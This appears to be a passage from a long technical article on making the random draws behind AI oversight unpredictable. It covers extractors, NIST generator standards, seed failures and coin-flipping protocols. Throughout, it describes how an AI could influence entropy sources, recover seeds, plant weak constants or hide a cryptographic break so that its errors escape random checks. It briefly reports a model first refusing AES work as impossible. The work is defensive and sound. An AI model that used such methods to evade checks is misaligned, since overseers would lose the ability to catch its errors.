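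Researchers took decades to reduce the min-entropy required in each sample to well below half its length. Jean Bourgain got slightly below half in 2005. Eshan Chattopadhyay and David Zuckerman later gave a construction that requires only a power of log n bits, and *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More* (2023) reduced this to a constant multiple of log n. These later constructions have larger errors. The error shrinks only as a power of 1/n in Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman's construction, and it is constant in the 2023 one. If the error were 1/n, a million-bit sample would give a distance of one in a million, and after a million draws the bound on the total distance would reach 1, which is the maximum possible and therefore guarantees nothing.

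Two papers from November 2026 achieve very small error with low-entropy sources. Li's *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* (2026) constructs an extractor for two independent sources, each with min-entropy of at least some fixed fraction of its length, such as 10% or 1%. The error can be exponentially small in the source length n, and the output is almost as long as theory allows. Lewko's *The Vinogradov system in finite fields and two-source extractors* (2026) independently gives an extractor that works for any fixed fraction and uses a simple polynomial formula. Both had help from AI models, and Li credits ChatGPT with important technical ideas in the proofs.

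Neither result is ready for use in a generator. Li's theorem applies to samples above an unspecified length, and the constants in Lewko's proof are so large that the guarantee begins only at impractical lengths. *An efficient construction of Raz's two-source randomness extractor with improved parameters* (Foreman, Wooltorton and colleagues, 2025) improves a more practical option, Ran Raz's extractor. It requires one source with min-entropy above half its length, but the other can be very poor. A designer could therefore pair a good electronic source with a much weaker one.

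Independence is hard to guarantee for physical sources, because two generators may share a power supply or a room. *Randomness Extraction from Somewhat Dependent Sources* shows that some dependence is tolerable. In its model, two samples each combine private randomness with a common influence, which may be hostile. Extraction is possible if each sample's min-entropy exceeds the length of the common influence in bits. If everything two generators share could be described in 100 bits, samples with somewhat more than 100 bits of min-entropy could suffice. An AI that controlled both generators through a fast connection could exceed any such limit on the common influence.

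A recent line of work replaces the second source with an assumption about computing power. *Extractors for samplable distributions* (2026) shows how to extract one bit from a single source, provided that a circuit of limited size could have produced the sample. The extractor's second input is the table of values of a function that is too hard for such circuits to compute. *Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026) also relies on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. This approach suits natural noise better than a source that a capable AI can influence, because the extractor has to use more computation than whatever shapes the source.

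### Sources that an AI can influence

Barak and colleagues designed their extractor for a device whose surroundings an adversary can partly control. In the game they describe, the adversary first lists up to 2^t probability distributions, one for each environment it can create, and each must have more than k bits of min-entropy. The designer then chooses the extractor's function at random and publishes it. After reading it, the adversary picks one of those environments, and the user applies the function to a sample produced there.

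The number t counts the yes-or-no properties that the adversary controls, such as whether the voltage is high or low. They proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − e over the choice of function, the output is within e of uniform in every environment on the list if

t = (k − m)/2 − 2 log₂(1/e) − 1.

For 512 bits of min-entropy, a 256-bit output and e = 2^−35, this gives t = 128 − 70 − 1 = 57. A slower design using a richer family of functions tolerates 667 properties with only 448 bits of min-entropy.

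The proof works because a random function is extremely unlikely to be bad for any given distribution. With 2^t distributions, the chance that it is bad for at least one is at most 2^t times as large, which is still tiny if the designer has left enough margin. Each additional property doubles the number of distributions and requires two more bits of min-entropy. The earlier example, which turned 256 bits into 128 within 2^−64 of uniform, leaves no such margin, because the formula gives t = −65. Producing 128 bits of the same quality while tolerating 57 properties requires 500 bits of min-entropy.

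A manufacturer can make a reasonable list of voltages, temperatures and clock speeds. Listing the possible conditions is harder when an AI runs programs beside the generator, because 57 yes-or-no choices amount to only about seven bytes of code. Most programs would probably have no distinct effect on the noise, but nobody could be sure of that in advance. Overseers can easily get a wide margin, since a sample with 10,000 bits of min-entropy would allow 4,807 choices, or about 600 bytes, for the same output. They still have to assume that every environment leaves enough min-entropy in the sample.

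The game also assumes that the adversary makes its list before the designer chooses the function. This may stop being true if one function stays in use for years, because its outputs affect the world that produces later samples. *Extracting Randomness from Extractor-Dependent Sources* (Dodis, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs, 2020) gives the example of a computer that gets randomness from the timing of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. Programs that use the extractor's earlier outputs can affect the timing of later interrupts.

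In this model, a source can run the extractor on any inputs and see the outputs before it produces its sample, but it does not know the seed. The sample must still have enough min-entropy for someone who knows the seed, and it must not be an input the source has already tried. Without the second condition, the source could try random inputs until an output began with 0 and then submit that input as its sample. The sample would have almost full min-entropy, but the first bit of the extractor's output would be predictable.

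Dodis and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a pseudorandom function can serve as the extractor, with its secret key as the seed. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power. When the function is used as an extractor, even someone who later learns the seed and has unlimited computing power cannot tell the output from uniformly random bits. But the theorem applies only if the source has limited computing power and the pseudorandom function is especially hard to break.

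They also showed that the source's computing power must be limited. With unlimited computing power, a source could learn from earlier outputs how the extractor behaves on nearly all inputs, then choose a new sample that would probably give a 0. If an AI can influence the source, the AI's computing power must be limited too, so the guarantee is computational.

The guarantee is weaker still if the AI also observes something about the sample itself, such as the rough timing of the interrupts. Some pseudorandom functions then fail completely. Dodis and colleagues built other extractors for this case under standard cryptographic assumptions, but these are secure only if both the source and the AI trying to predict the output have limited computing power.

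If overseers need only an occasional seed, they can avoid this problem by recording the sample first and then rolling dice for the extractor's seed. Because the dice are rolled later, the AI cannot fit the sample to the function they select. The AI may even watch the dice through a camera, because the extractor works with a public seed and the electronic source keeps the result unpredictable. The sample must still contain enough min-entropy, and the AI must not be able to replace it or read it from memory.

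### When the adversary controls some of the blocks

An AI might leave most of a sample alone but control parts of it completely. Extraction theorists model this as a sequence of blocks in which the good blocks are independent and random, and an adversary chooses the bad ones. An online adversary sees each block as it arrives, so its choices can depend on earlier blocks but not later ones. The same model describes several players who contribute bits in turn. The overseers do not know which blocks are bad, and they have no independent seed.

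A few bad bits can have a large effect. Suppose a majority vote over 10,000 bits decides the draw, and the adversary controls 300 of them. The number of ones among the 9,700 fair bits is typically within about 50 of its average, so the adversary can set all 300 of its bits to the result it wants and get that result about 99.9% of the time.

Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2024) proved in *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* that no function can extract a bit with an error below 1% when 3% of the bits are bad. Earlier work had shown that, with enough blocks, extraction can fail even when 99% of them are good. Extraction is possible when the bad share is smaller, and the paper gives an extractor for ℓ single bits that tolerates a number of bad bits proportional to ℓ / log ℓ. The extractor uses the bits to simulate an election, then outputs a value from the winner. Its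 stated error is 1%, which could eliminate a check that should happen 1% of the time.

Condensing is less ambitious than extracting. A condenser's output has a higher entropy rate (min-entropy per bit) than its input but may not be uniform. If the output has m bits and a min-entropy of m − g, it is g bits short of full min-entropy. An extractor is a condenser with g = 0. Both usually allow a small statistical error e.

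*On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach, 2023) found a sharp threshold at one half. If more than half of the blocks are good and uniform, and the blocks are long compared with their number, there is a condenser whose output is missing only on the order of log₂(m/e) bits. The 2023 proof shows that such condensers exist but does not give a way to compute most of them. The 2024 paper gives efficient constructions for sequences in which 51% of the blocks are good, and these work with much shorter blocks.

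The simplest construction splits the sequence in half. More than half of all blocks are good, so each half must contain some good ones, and the first half has a guaranteed amount of min-entropy. The second half contains random values that the adversary could not foresee when it chose its blocks in the first half, so the condenser can use the second half as a flawed seed for processing the first. Some bits are still missing because the adversary can spoil part of this seed.

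The case of two blocks, one good and one bad, shows why condensing fails at the threshold. Given any function that turns the two blocks into m bits, the adversary chooses which block to control. If some value of the first block leaves no more than about 2^(m/2) possible outputs, the adversary controls the first block and always uses that value. Otherwise, every value of the first block leaves more outputs possible, and some set of about 2^(m/2) outputs can be reached from a large share of those values. The adversary then controls the second block and steers the output into that set whenever it can. In both cases, the output has little more than m/2 bits of min-entropy.

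If the adversary sees all the good blocks before it chooses the bad ones, condensing hardly helps, even when more than half the blocks are good. The 2023 paper proves that the output's entropy rate in this case cannot rise noticeably above the share of good blocks. Overseers who combine blocks from different sources should therefore record each one as soon as it arrives, so that nobody can change an early block after seeing a later one.

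### What missing bits cost

The earlier limit on sources that fall short of full min-entropy also applies to a condensed string. If the string is g bits short, an event that would have probability p with perfectly fair bits has probability at most 2^g × p + e, where e is the condenser's statistical error.

That is enough for a scheme that fails only through an unlikely coincidence. In the earlier example, where 5% of a computation's steps are wrong, 60 random checks miss every error with a probability of 4.6%. If the string that selects the steps is missing ten bits of randomness, the bound on that probability becomes 1,024 times as large, which puts it above 100% and makes it useless. But each additional check multiplies the ideal probability by 0.95, so 196 checks bring the bound back to about 4.6%. The number of extra checks needed is proportional to the number of missing bits.

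But the limit sets no minimum probability, so with a shortfall of only 0.074 bits, a check meant to happen 5% of the time could never happen. The counterfactual oracle works only if erasures happen, so a condensed string is not a safe way to decide when to erase an answer.

Checking a random 1% of answers is an intermediate case. Suppose one long condensed string decides which of 10,000 answers people will check. With an ideal string, the probability of no checks is 0.99^10,000, or about 2^−145. Ten missing bits raise this to at most 2^−135, so at least one check is still practically certain, apart from the error e. But the adversary could use the ten missing bits to protect particular answers. With an ideal string, the probability that 689 chosen answers all go unchecked is just above 2^−10, so a string with ten missing bits could exempt all of them every time.

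| Missing bits | Random checks needed to keep the chance of missing a 5% error rate at about 4.6% | Chosen answers that could always escape a 1% check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 74 | 68 |
| 10 | 196 | 689 |
| 74 | 1,060 | 5,103 |

The last row gives a plausible size for a real condenser. For an output of 1,024 bits and an error of 2^−64, log₂(m/e) is 74, but the theorem's constant factor could make the true number larger.

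Some computations can make up for the missing bits. The 2023 paper describes running a randomized algorithm with a seeded extractor under every possible short seed, then taking the majority answer. Most seeds give nearly uniform bits, so the majority is probably right. This works for a question with a correct answer, such as whether a number is prime, but not for a safety draw. A coin toss has no correct answer, and a majority vote over every seed is just another fixed function of the string that the adversary has influenced.

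## Stretching a short seed into many bits

A hundred rolls of a die provide enough randomness for a 256-bit seed, and a deterministic generator can turn that seed into more bits than any oversight scheme will use. Those bits are unpredictable only while the AI cannot learn the seed, guess it or compute it from the output.

The output soon contains enough information to identify the seed. Suppose a generator decides which 1% of answers people check, and the AI can see which ones they checked. Each decision to check or skip an answer then carries about 0.08 bits of information, so about 3,200 decisions are usually enough to identify a 256-bit seed. An AI with unlimited computing power could find that seed and predict every later check. A real AI would have to search about 10^77 possibilities unless it found a shortcut, so the guarantee depends on the AI having limited computing power and no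 such shortcut.

### State, output, update and reseed

*Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), better known as SP 800-90A, specifies three designs. Two use a hash function, and one uses a block cipher such as AES. One of the three, HMAC_DRBG, uses HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. The generator's state, or memory, holds a secret key K, a secret value V and a counter of requests. With the common hash function SHA-256, K and V are 256 bits each.

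To produce output, the generator computes

V ← HMAC(K, V)

and releases the new V, repeating this step until it has enough bits. It then updates its state:

K ← HMAC(K, V ‖ 0), followed by V ← HMAC(K, V).

Here ‖ joins two strings and 0 stands for a byte of zeros. The new key overwrites the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to invert HMAC.

Reseeding extends the update by mixing in fresh random bits. The new state depends on both the old state and the fresh bits, so it remains secret if the AI lacks either. This is why Barker and Kelsey prefer reseeding a generator to starting a new one. If the entropy source has failed unnoticed, a reseeded generator still has its earlier randomness, while a new one would have none.

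The block-cipher design, CTR_DRBG, encrypts a series of counter values and outputs the results. At the end of each request, it encrypts a few more values and uses the results to replace its key and counter.

### What the standards require

The current edition of SP 800-90A, from 2015, allows at most 2^19 bits (64 kilobytes) per request and 2^48 requests between reseedings for all but one older cipher. At a million requests a day, a generator would take about 770,000 years to reach the second limit, so oversight schemes need to reseed because of possible leaks rather than the request limit. The standard also requires operators to keep the seed secret and forbids using one seed for two generators. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced a revision that will add a design based on the SHAKE hash functions. According to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), the revision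 was still under way in April 2026.

A companion standard, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (SP 800-90C; Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), covers how to connect a generator to an entropy source. It describes a generator's security strength as a number of bits, s, meaning that breaking the generator should take about 2^s computations. Starting a generator directly from an entropy source requires 3s/2 bits of min-entropy. For a strength of 256, that is 384 bits, which would take 149 rolls of a die instead of the 100 needed for 256 bits. Reseeding requires only s bits.

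The standard also states how closely the output should resemble ideal random bits. Suppose an adversary that can perform 2^w computations receives either the generator's output or ideal bits, with equal probability, and has to say which. It should be right with probability at most

½ + 2^(w − s − 1) + ε,

where ε is at most 2^−32 and the total output is at most 2^64 bits. For s = 256 and w = 100, the middle term is only 2^−157, so ε is the larger one.

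This bound protects rare checks, which min-entropy does not. If checks happened less often than intended, the adversary could use that to tell the output from ideal bits. The probability of a check can therefore differ from its intended value by at most twice the adversary's advantage over a coin flip, or about one in two billion in this example. But NIST presents the bound as an expectation about well-studied algorithms, and nobody has proved that they are as hard to break as the bound assumes.

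SP 800-90C defines four kinds of construction, which differ mainly in their access to fresh entropy.

| Construction | Fresh entropy after the first seed | Recovery if the state leaks |
|---|---|---|
| RBG1 | None | None; operators must replace it |
| RBG2 | From its own source, if it supports reseeding | At the next reseeding |
| RBG3 | From its own physical source, for every output | At the next output |
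| RBGC, a tree of generators on one computer | The root uses an outside source; the others usually use their parent | At the next reseeding, if the generator that supplies the new seed is sound |

### When the state leaks

An AI that reads the state can run the algorithm forward to compute all the output until the next reseeding, but it should not be able to run the algorithm backwards to recover earlier output. Barker and Kelsey call the protection of earlier output backtracking resistance, and the protection of later output prediction resistance. If an AI reads the state at noon and the generator reseeds at midnight, the AI can predict every check in between. It cannot work out the morning's draws from the state, and it can't predict draws after midnight unless it also sees the fresh bits or reads the state again.

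The fresh bits have to arrive in one large batch. Suppose a generator adds ten unpredictable bits every hour. An AI that knows the generator's state and sees enough output each hour can try all 1,024 possibilities to find the new state, and can repeat this indefinitely. After a day, the generator has received 240 bits of entropy, but the AI still knows its state. If the generator had saved those bits and added them all at once, the AI would have had to search 2^240 possibilities.

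Barker and colleagues point out that the generator and the software that uses it may both fail to detect a leak, so overseers should reseed on a schedule or just before each important draw. The standard also advises against generating bits in advance and storing them, which matters here because a file listing next week's checks would be as useful to an AI as the generator's state.

Woodage and Shumow's *An Analysis of NIST SP 800-90A* proves that both hash-based designs provide these guarantees in an idealised model that treats the hash function as perfectly random, with one exception. HMAC_DRBG does not fully hide its past output if the calling program omits the optional extra string it can pass with each request. The final update then sets V to HMAC(K, last output block), so anyone who later reads K and V can confirm a guess at that block. Supplying any extra string, even a public one such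 as the time, avoids the problem.

They also warned that the generator replaces its key only at the end of a request, so a partial leak in the middle of a long request can expose the rest of the output. They found that the CTR_DRBG versions in two widely used libraries, OpenSSL and mbed TLS, allowed this. A safety draw needs only a few bits, so the software can make a separate short request for each decision. Hoang and Shen (2020), in *Security Analysis of NIST CTR-DRBG*, later proved that the block-cipher design also meets the standard security goal.

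Proofs about a design do not guarantee that a program implements it correctly. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) gives a computer-checked proof that one real program follows the standard and that its output looks random under the usual assumptions about the hash function. The proof does not cover the security of seeding and reseeding, where most of the known failures began.

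### Too few possible seeds

In September 2006, the maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, changed their copy of OpenSSL to stop a testing tool's warnings about uninitialised memory. After the change, OpenSSL's random number generator mixed in the number of random bytes it received but not the bytes themselves (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009, *When Private Keys are Public*). Until someone noticed the error in May 2008, the only unpredictable input was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. The generator could therefore produce only 32,767 different streams on a given type of processor, or 98,301 across all three types, according to the Debian Wiki.

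Fixing the software did not replace the keys it had already produced. Yilek and colleagues surveyed more than 50,000 web servers, starting four days after the announcement, and found weak keys on 751. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable. Heninger's *Random number generation done wrong* (2017) reports 31,111 remote-login servers with such keys in 2013. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) found at least 855 domains still using them to sign email, about a quarter of a percent of those checked, according to Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024). Overseers who discover a faulty generator would likewise have to discard every seed and list of future checks it had produced.

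*Mining Your Ps and Qs*, a 2012 paper by Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman, reported a more widespread problem, which they found by scanning the internet. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Factoring one product is impractical, but if two products share a prime, a computer can find it almost instantly. Two devices that start with the same generator state may choose the same first prime, then receive different inputs and choose different second primes. By comparing keys, the team recovered the private keys of 0.50% of the secure web servers, about 64,000 machines, and 0.03% of the remote-login servers. Poor randomness in signatures let them recover the private keys of another 1.03% of the remote-login servers, which used a different type of key.

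Most of the affected machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices that generated keys soon after first starting, before Linux had collected enough entropy. Since 2014, Linux has offered programs a system call for random bits that waits until the generator is properly seeded. The same precaution makes sense for an oversight server started from a standard disk image, because copies of that image may begin in nearly the same state.

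### Guessable seeds

A long, random-looking seed can also come from something easy to guess. In 2000, NIST published five elliptic curves, P-192 to P-521, for cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had derived each curve from an unexplained 160-bit seed, and some people suspected the NSA of choosing seeds that gave curves only it could break. The NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas reportedly said the seeds came from hashing English sentences he had since forgotten, so people searched for the sentences.

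In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a separate program. The seeds came from drand48, a simple, non-cryptographic generator found on most Unix systems, which someone had started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

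This made a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, too few to target a small class of weak curves. About half of the suitable seeds the generator produced were never published, and nobody has explained why.

Having few possible seeds makes the curves more trustworthy but would ruin a safety draw. If a 160-bit seed depends only on the second at which a program started, an AI that knows the date has at most 86,400 possible values to consider. Hashing the time makes the seed look more random but does not increase the number of possible values.

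Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found similar practices when they compared how popular open-source machine-learning frameworks generate random numbers. There was no consensus on how to choose seeds, and some frameworks used a fixed string or the system time. Researchers often fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment exactly, which is sensible when choosing a model's initial weights. But if a programmer reuses the same function to select answers for checking, the AI could compute in advance which answers will be checked.

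The table shows how little an AI would have to observe if people checked 1% of answers, and the AI saw which ones they checked and knew the generator's algorithm.

| Origin of the seed | Possible seeds | Decisions that identify the seed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value in public code | 1 | 0 |
| Debian's process ID, processor type known | 32,767 | About 190 |
| Clock in seconds, date known | 86,400 | About 200 |
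| Clock in seconds, any time in two years | 63 million | About 320 |
| 256 random bits | 10^77 | About 3,200, but no feasible search |

In every row but the last, an ordinary computer could try all the seeds. At 10,000 answers a day, the AI would see enough within an hour to tell which seed was right.

Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that searches a library's source code for random functions and replaces the insecure ones when the program runs. They tested it on PyTorch, a widely used framework. Checking the source code in advance slowed programs moderately, while running statistical tests on the numbers during execution slowed them much more. Statistical tests also would not have caught the Debian fault, because each stream looked random on its own.

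### Repeated states

A good seed does not help if the generator uses the same state twice. This can happen with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that operators can save and restore, because the saved copy, or snapshot, includes the generator's state. If operators restore a snapshot twice, both machines will produce the same numbers until they receive different inputs.

In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed that browsers and web servers restored from snapshots reused secret random values, which could expose private connections and a server's signing key. In *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux* (2014), Adam Everspaugh and colleagues found that Linux's random number generator could produce the same bits each time someone restored the same snapshot.

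AI developers often run a model many times in identical virtual machines. If the generator for the safety draws is inside the machine, every run may check the same steps of the model's work. A model that learned which steps were checked in one run, perhaps through training or a shared file, could predict the checks in the next. The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues restores a prover from a snapshot before each question, so it works only if the verifier's generator is outside that snapshot.

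Since 2022, Linux has been able to reseed after a snapshot is restored, which it detects by reading an identifier that the host computer changes at each restore. A program that keeps its own generator still has to reseed it. It is simpler to keep the generator on a separate machine that nobody restores, or to request fresh entropy before each draw.

Programs that copy themselves have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenSSL included the process ID in its generator so that two copies of a program would not produce identical numbers. In Debian's faulty version, the process ID was the only source of variation left.

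### Planted weaknesses

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST included in the first edition of SP 800-90A in 2006, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a secret number that connected them. With about 32 bytes of output, that person could compute the generator's state and predict all later output. Everyone else would be unable to do this, and the output would still look random to them.

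The NSA had supplied the points. Woodage and Shumow write that documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed the suspicion of a backdoor. According to Dark Reading (2014), NIST removed the generator from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence.

The firewall maker Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its products with a different second point. It also meant to pass the output through another generator, which would have hidden the values an attacker needed, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's point with a different one in the source code. Anyone who knew the secret number for the new point could then decrypt customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the unauthorised code in December 2015. It first restored its own point and later replaced the generator.

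An AI that writes code could make a change like this. Replacing one long constant with another doesn't change the program's structure, and neither a statistical test nor an ordinary functional test would reveal it. Overseers can avoid generators that depend on unexplained constants and compare the installed code with a version that people have reviewed. They also need to test that each protective step runs, because Juniper's second generator existed in the code but did nothing.

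### Models that learn to predict generators

In each of these cases, the attacker exploited a fault in the seed, the state or the design. A neural network might also learn to predict a generator from its output alone. Researchers have tested this on simple generators that were not designed to resist an adversary.

The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the previous one:

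x(t+1) = (a × x(t) + c) mod m.

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. The drand48 generator behind the elliptic-curve seeds is of this type, with m = 2^48. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao Tao, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences from many such generators. They then tested whether the models could continue sequences with values of a and c not used in training. The models succeeded for moduli up to 2^32 when m was the same in training and testing. When m was also new, they succeeded up to 2^16, estimating m from the sequence and then using its factors to make predictions.

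Later in 2025, Tao and Barkeshli tested transformers on permuted congruential generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These generators scramble their internal number before releasing part of it, and NumPy, a standard library for scientific computing, uses a large one by default. Models with up to 50 million parameters learned to predict versions with moduli up to 2^22, even when the generator released only one bit at a time, as a coin flip in an oversight scheme would.

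The number of outputs a model needed grew roughly as the square root of m. For m = 2^22, that is about 2,000. NumPy's version has m = 2^128, so the same trend would require about 2^64 outputs, or 18 billion billion. Training also became much harder as m grew, and when m was 2^20 or more, the models had to learn from smaller generators first.

A large m does not make simple generators safe, because mathematicians have known for decades how to recover the state of many of them without machine learning. The Mersenne Twister is the default generator in Python's "random" module and one of the most common in machine-learning software. An AI that can write a short program could recover its entire state from 624 complete 32-bit outputs.

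The transformer experiments used small generators with a simple mathematical structure, and in the RNGGuard study, Prabhu and colleagues found insecure choices in the software around generators. Neither broke a sound cryptographic generator. A programmer can avoid both problems by using the operating system's cryptographic generator for safety draws. It is slower than the generators that frameworks use to shuffle training data, but each decision needs only a few bits, so the added time is negligible.

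### An AI that does cryptanalysis

A capable AI might instead find a new mathematical weakness in the hash function or cipher inside a cryptographic generator. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the results of asking the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for such weaknesses.

| Algorithm | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
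| HAWK-256, a proposed signature scheme | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds | Impractical; needs 2^105 chosen inputs | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA cipher reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 operations | Fewer than 2^30 inputs and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 cipher reduced to 6 of its 32 rounds | More than 2^70 pairs of inputs and 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
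| Salsa20, SHA-1 and Poseidon | Varies | Less than 10 times better |

The attack on HAWK made its smallest version about 67 million times easier to break. HAWK was only a candidate in a NIST competition, so no deployed system depended on it, and its larger versions are still impractical to attack. The full versions of AES, LEA and Serpent remain unbroken. Attacks on a few rounds of a cipher help researchers judge its safety margin, but the work needed to break it usually grows enormously with each additional round.

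The AES result threatens a generator even less than the number of rounds suggests. The attack requires encrypting 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choice under a single key. CTR_DRBG encrypts counter values that the attacker does not choose, and it releases at most 4,096 blocks before changing the key. An AI watching the safety draws would see far less than that, since each draw reveals only whether a check took place.

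A 256-bit generator also has a large security margin. Making the best attack 800 times faster would reduce its strength by fewer than ten bits, to about 246. A sudden break is a greater concern than gradual progress. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's competitions, which researchers completely broke in an hour on a laptop. But SIKE was relatively new, while cryptographers have studied AES since before NIST adopted it in 2001.

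Rapid progress makes any forecast based on these results less reliable. Anthropic reports that within one year, language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours of work, and each of the two main results cost roughly $100,000. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark released at the same time, tests models on a range of historical algorithms. The benchmark may help people follow later progress.

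Overseers could easily underestimate a model's ability. Claude at first refused to work on AES, saying that improvement was impossible, and found its attack only after a researcher repeatedly urged it to try. The two researchers who checked the attack, neither a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If a model found a break and didn't disclose it, the only sign might be that its mistakes kept escaping the random checks.

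However, timing favours the overseers, because a safety draw usually has to stay unpredictable only until the AI has committed its answer. An encrypted medical record, by comparison, may have to stay secret for fifty years. An attack that takes a month is useless against a generator that reseeds every day with enough fresh entropy, and an attack that somebody discovers next year cannot change today's checks.

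Programming errors are a more immediate danger than flaws in the mathematics. Anthropic says Claude has already found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by incorrect implementation. An AI trying to predict the random checks on it would probably do better to look for another mistake like Debian's than to attack AES.

Overseers can also reduce their dependence on the computational assumption. A million decisions a day with 64 random bits each require about 740 bits a second. The ring-oscillator chip that Markettos and Moore examined produced 50,000 raw bits a second, so a physical source could supply new bits for every safety draw. One version of the RBG3 construction XORs such bits with a deterministic generator's output, so an AI that had broken the cryptography still could not predict a check unless the physical source had also failed.

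## Drawing jointly so that no single party controls the result

In most arrangements described so far, the overseers run the generator and everyone else has to trust them. This works poorly for debate, where neither of the two AI models should control the chance events. It also leaves the overseers unprotected if someone has compromised their generator, and it gives the AI no evidence that the draw was fair. Instead, several parties can each contribute a number and combine the numbers into one result.

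### Why adding contributions works

Suppose that people check an answer whenever a draw from 0 to 99 comes up 0. The overseers pick x, the AI picks y, and the draw is the remainder when x + y is divided by 100. If the AI picks 37, a check happens only when x is 63, and if it picks 5, only when x is 95. For any y, exactly one of the 100 possible values of x triggers a check, so the probability is 1% as long as x is uniform and independent of y.

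Conversely, if the AI's number is uniform and independent of the overseers' number, the draw is fair even if the overseers' generator is broken. With more contributors, one number that is uniform and independent of the others is still enough. The same is true when overseers combine several sources with XOR, which is this method with remainders after division by 2.

The difficult part is keeping the two choices independent. If the AI learns that the overseers picked 63, it can avoid a check by sending any number except 37. Messages on a network never arrive at exactly the same moment, so one party could always wait for the other's number before choosing its own.

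### Commit first, reveal later

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for their car. Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice say that the coin came up tails. In Blum's solution, Alice first sends Bob a commitment, a message that fixes her choice without revealing it. Bob then guesses, and Alice reveals her choice.

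The commitment uses a large number n, the product of two secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Bob chooses the primes and sends Alice only n. She picks a random number x and sends him the remainder of x² after division by n. Four numbers give that same remainder when squared and divided by n. The Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute quickly, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the sign for Alice's x, and she then sends him x so that he can check.

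For example, with n = 21 = 3 × 7, Alice might pick 2 and send 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The sign is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob cannot tell which sign Alice's number has, however much computing power he uses. To cheat, Alice would need to know one number of each sign. But the difference between two such numbers shares a factor with n, as 5 − 2 = 3 does here, so finding both is as hard as factoring n.

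Blum used 160-digit values of n and assumed that a thousand of the fastest supercomputers of 1980 could not factor such a number in five years. Researchers factored a 160-digit number in 2003. This did not compromise coin tosses from the 1980s, because Alice only has to be unable to factor n until she reveals x.

Modern software usually commits by publishing a cryptographic hash of the chosen value combined with a long random string. Without the string, an AI could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched. If both parties commit, each should also include its own name in what it hashes. Otherwise the second party could copy the first one's commitment, wait for it to be opened and repeat the opening, so that the XOR of the two values would always be 0.

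Blum's protocol also suits oversight because Alice knows the result as soon as Bob has guessed, but Bob does not learn it until she reveals x. If the overseers play Alice and the AI plays Bob, the overseers learn which answers to check before the AI does. They can later open the commitment to prove that they did not choose those answers themselves. Blum recommended the method for any situation in which one party must use random numbers hidden from its opponent but would rather choose the numbers itself.

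### Refusing to reveal

Alice can still gain by hanging up. Once Bob has guessed, she knows whether she has lost, and she may claim that his message never arrived. If they then start again, she wins the first toss half the time and wins the second in half of the remaining cases:

½ + ½ × ½ = 75%.

A redraw distorts rare events much more. If a check should happen 1% of the time and the party that wants to avoid it can reject one result and draw again, the check happens only when both draws select it, which is once in 10,000 attempts.

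| Refusals followed by a redraw | Chance of getting a preferred 50% result | Chance that a 1% check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| One | 75% | 0.01% |
| Two | 87.5% | 0.0001% |
| Three | 93.75% | 0.000001% |

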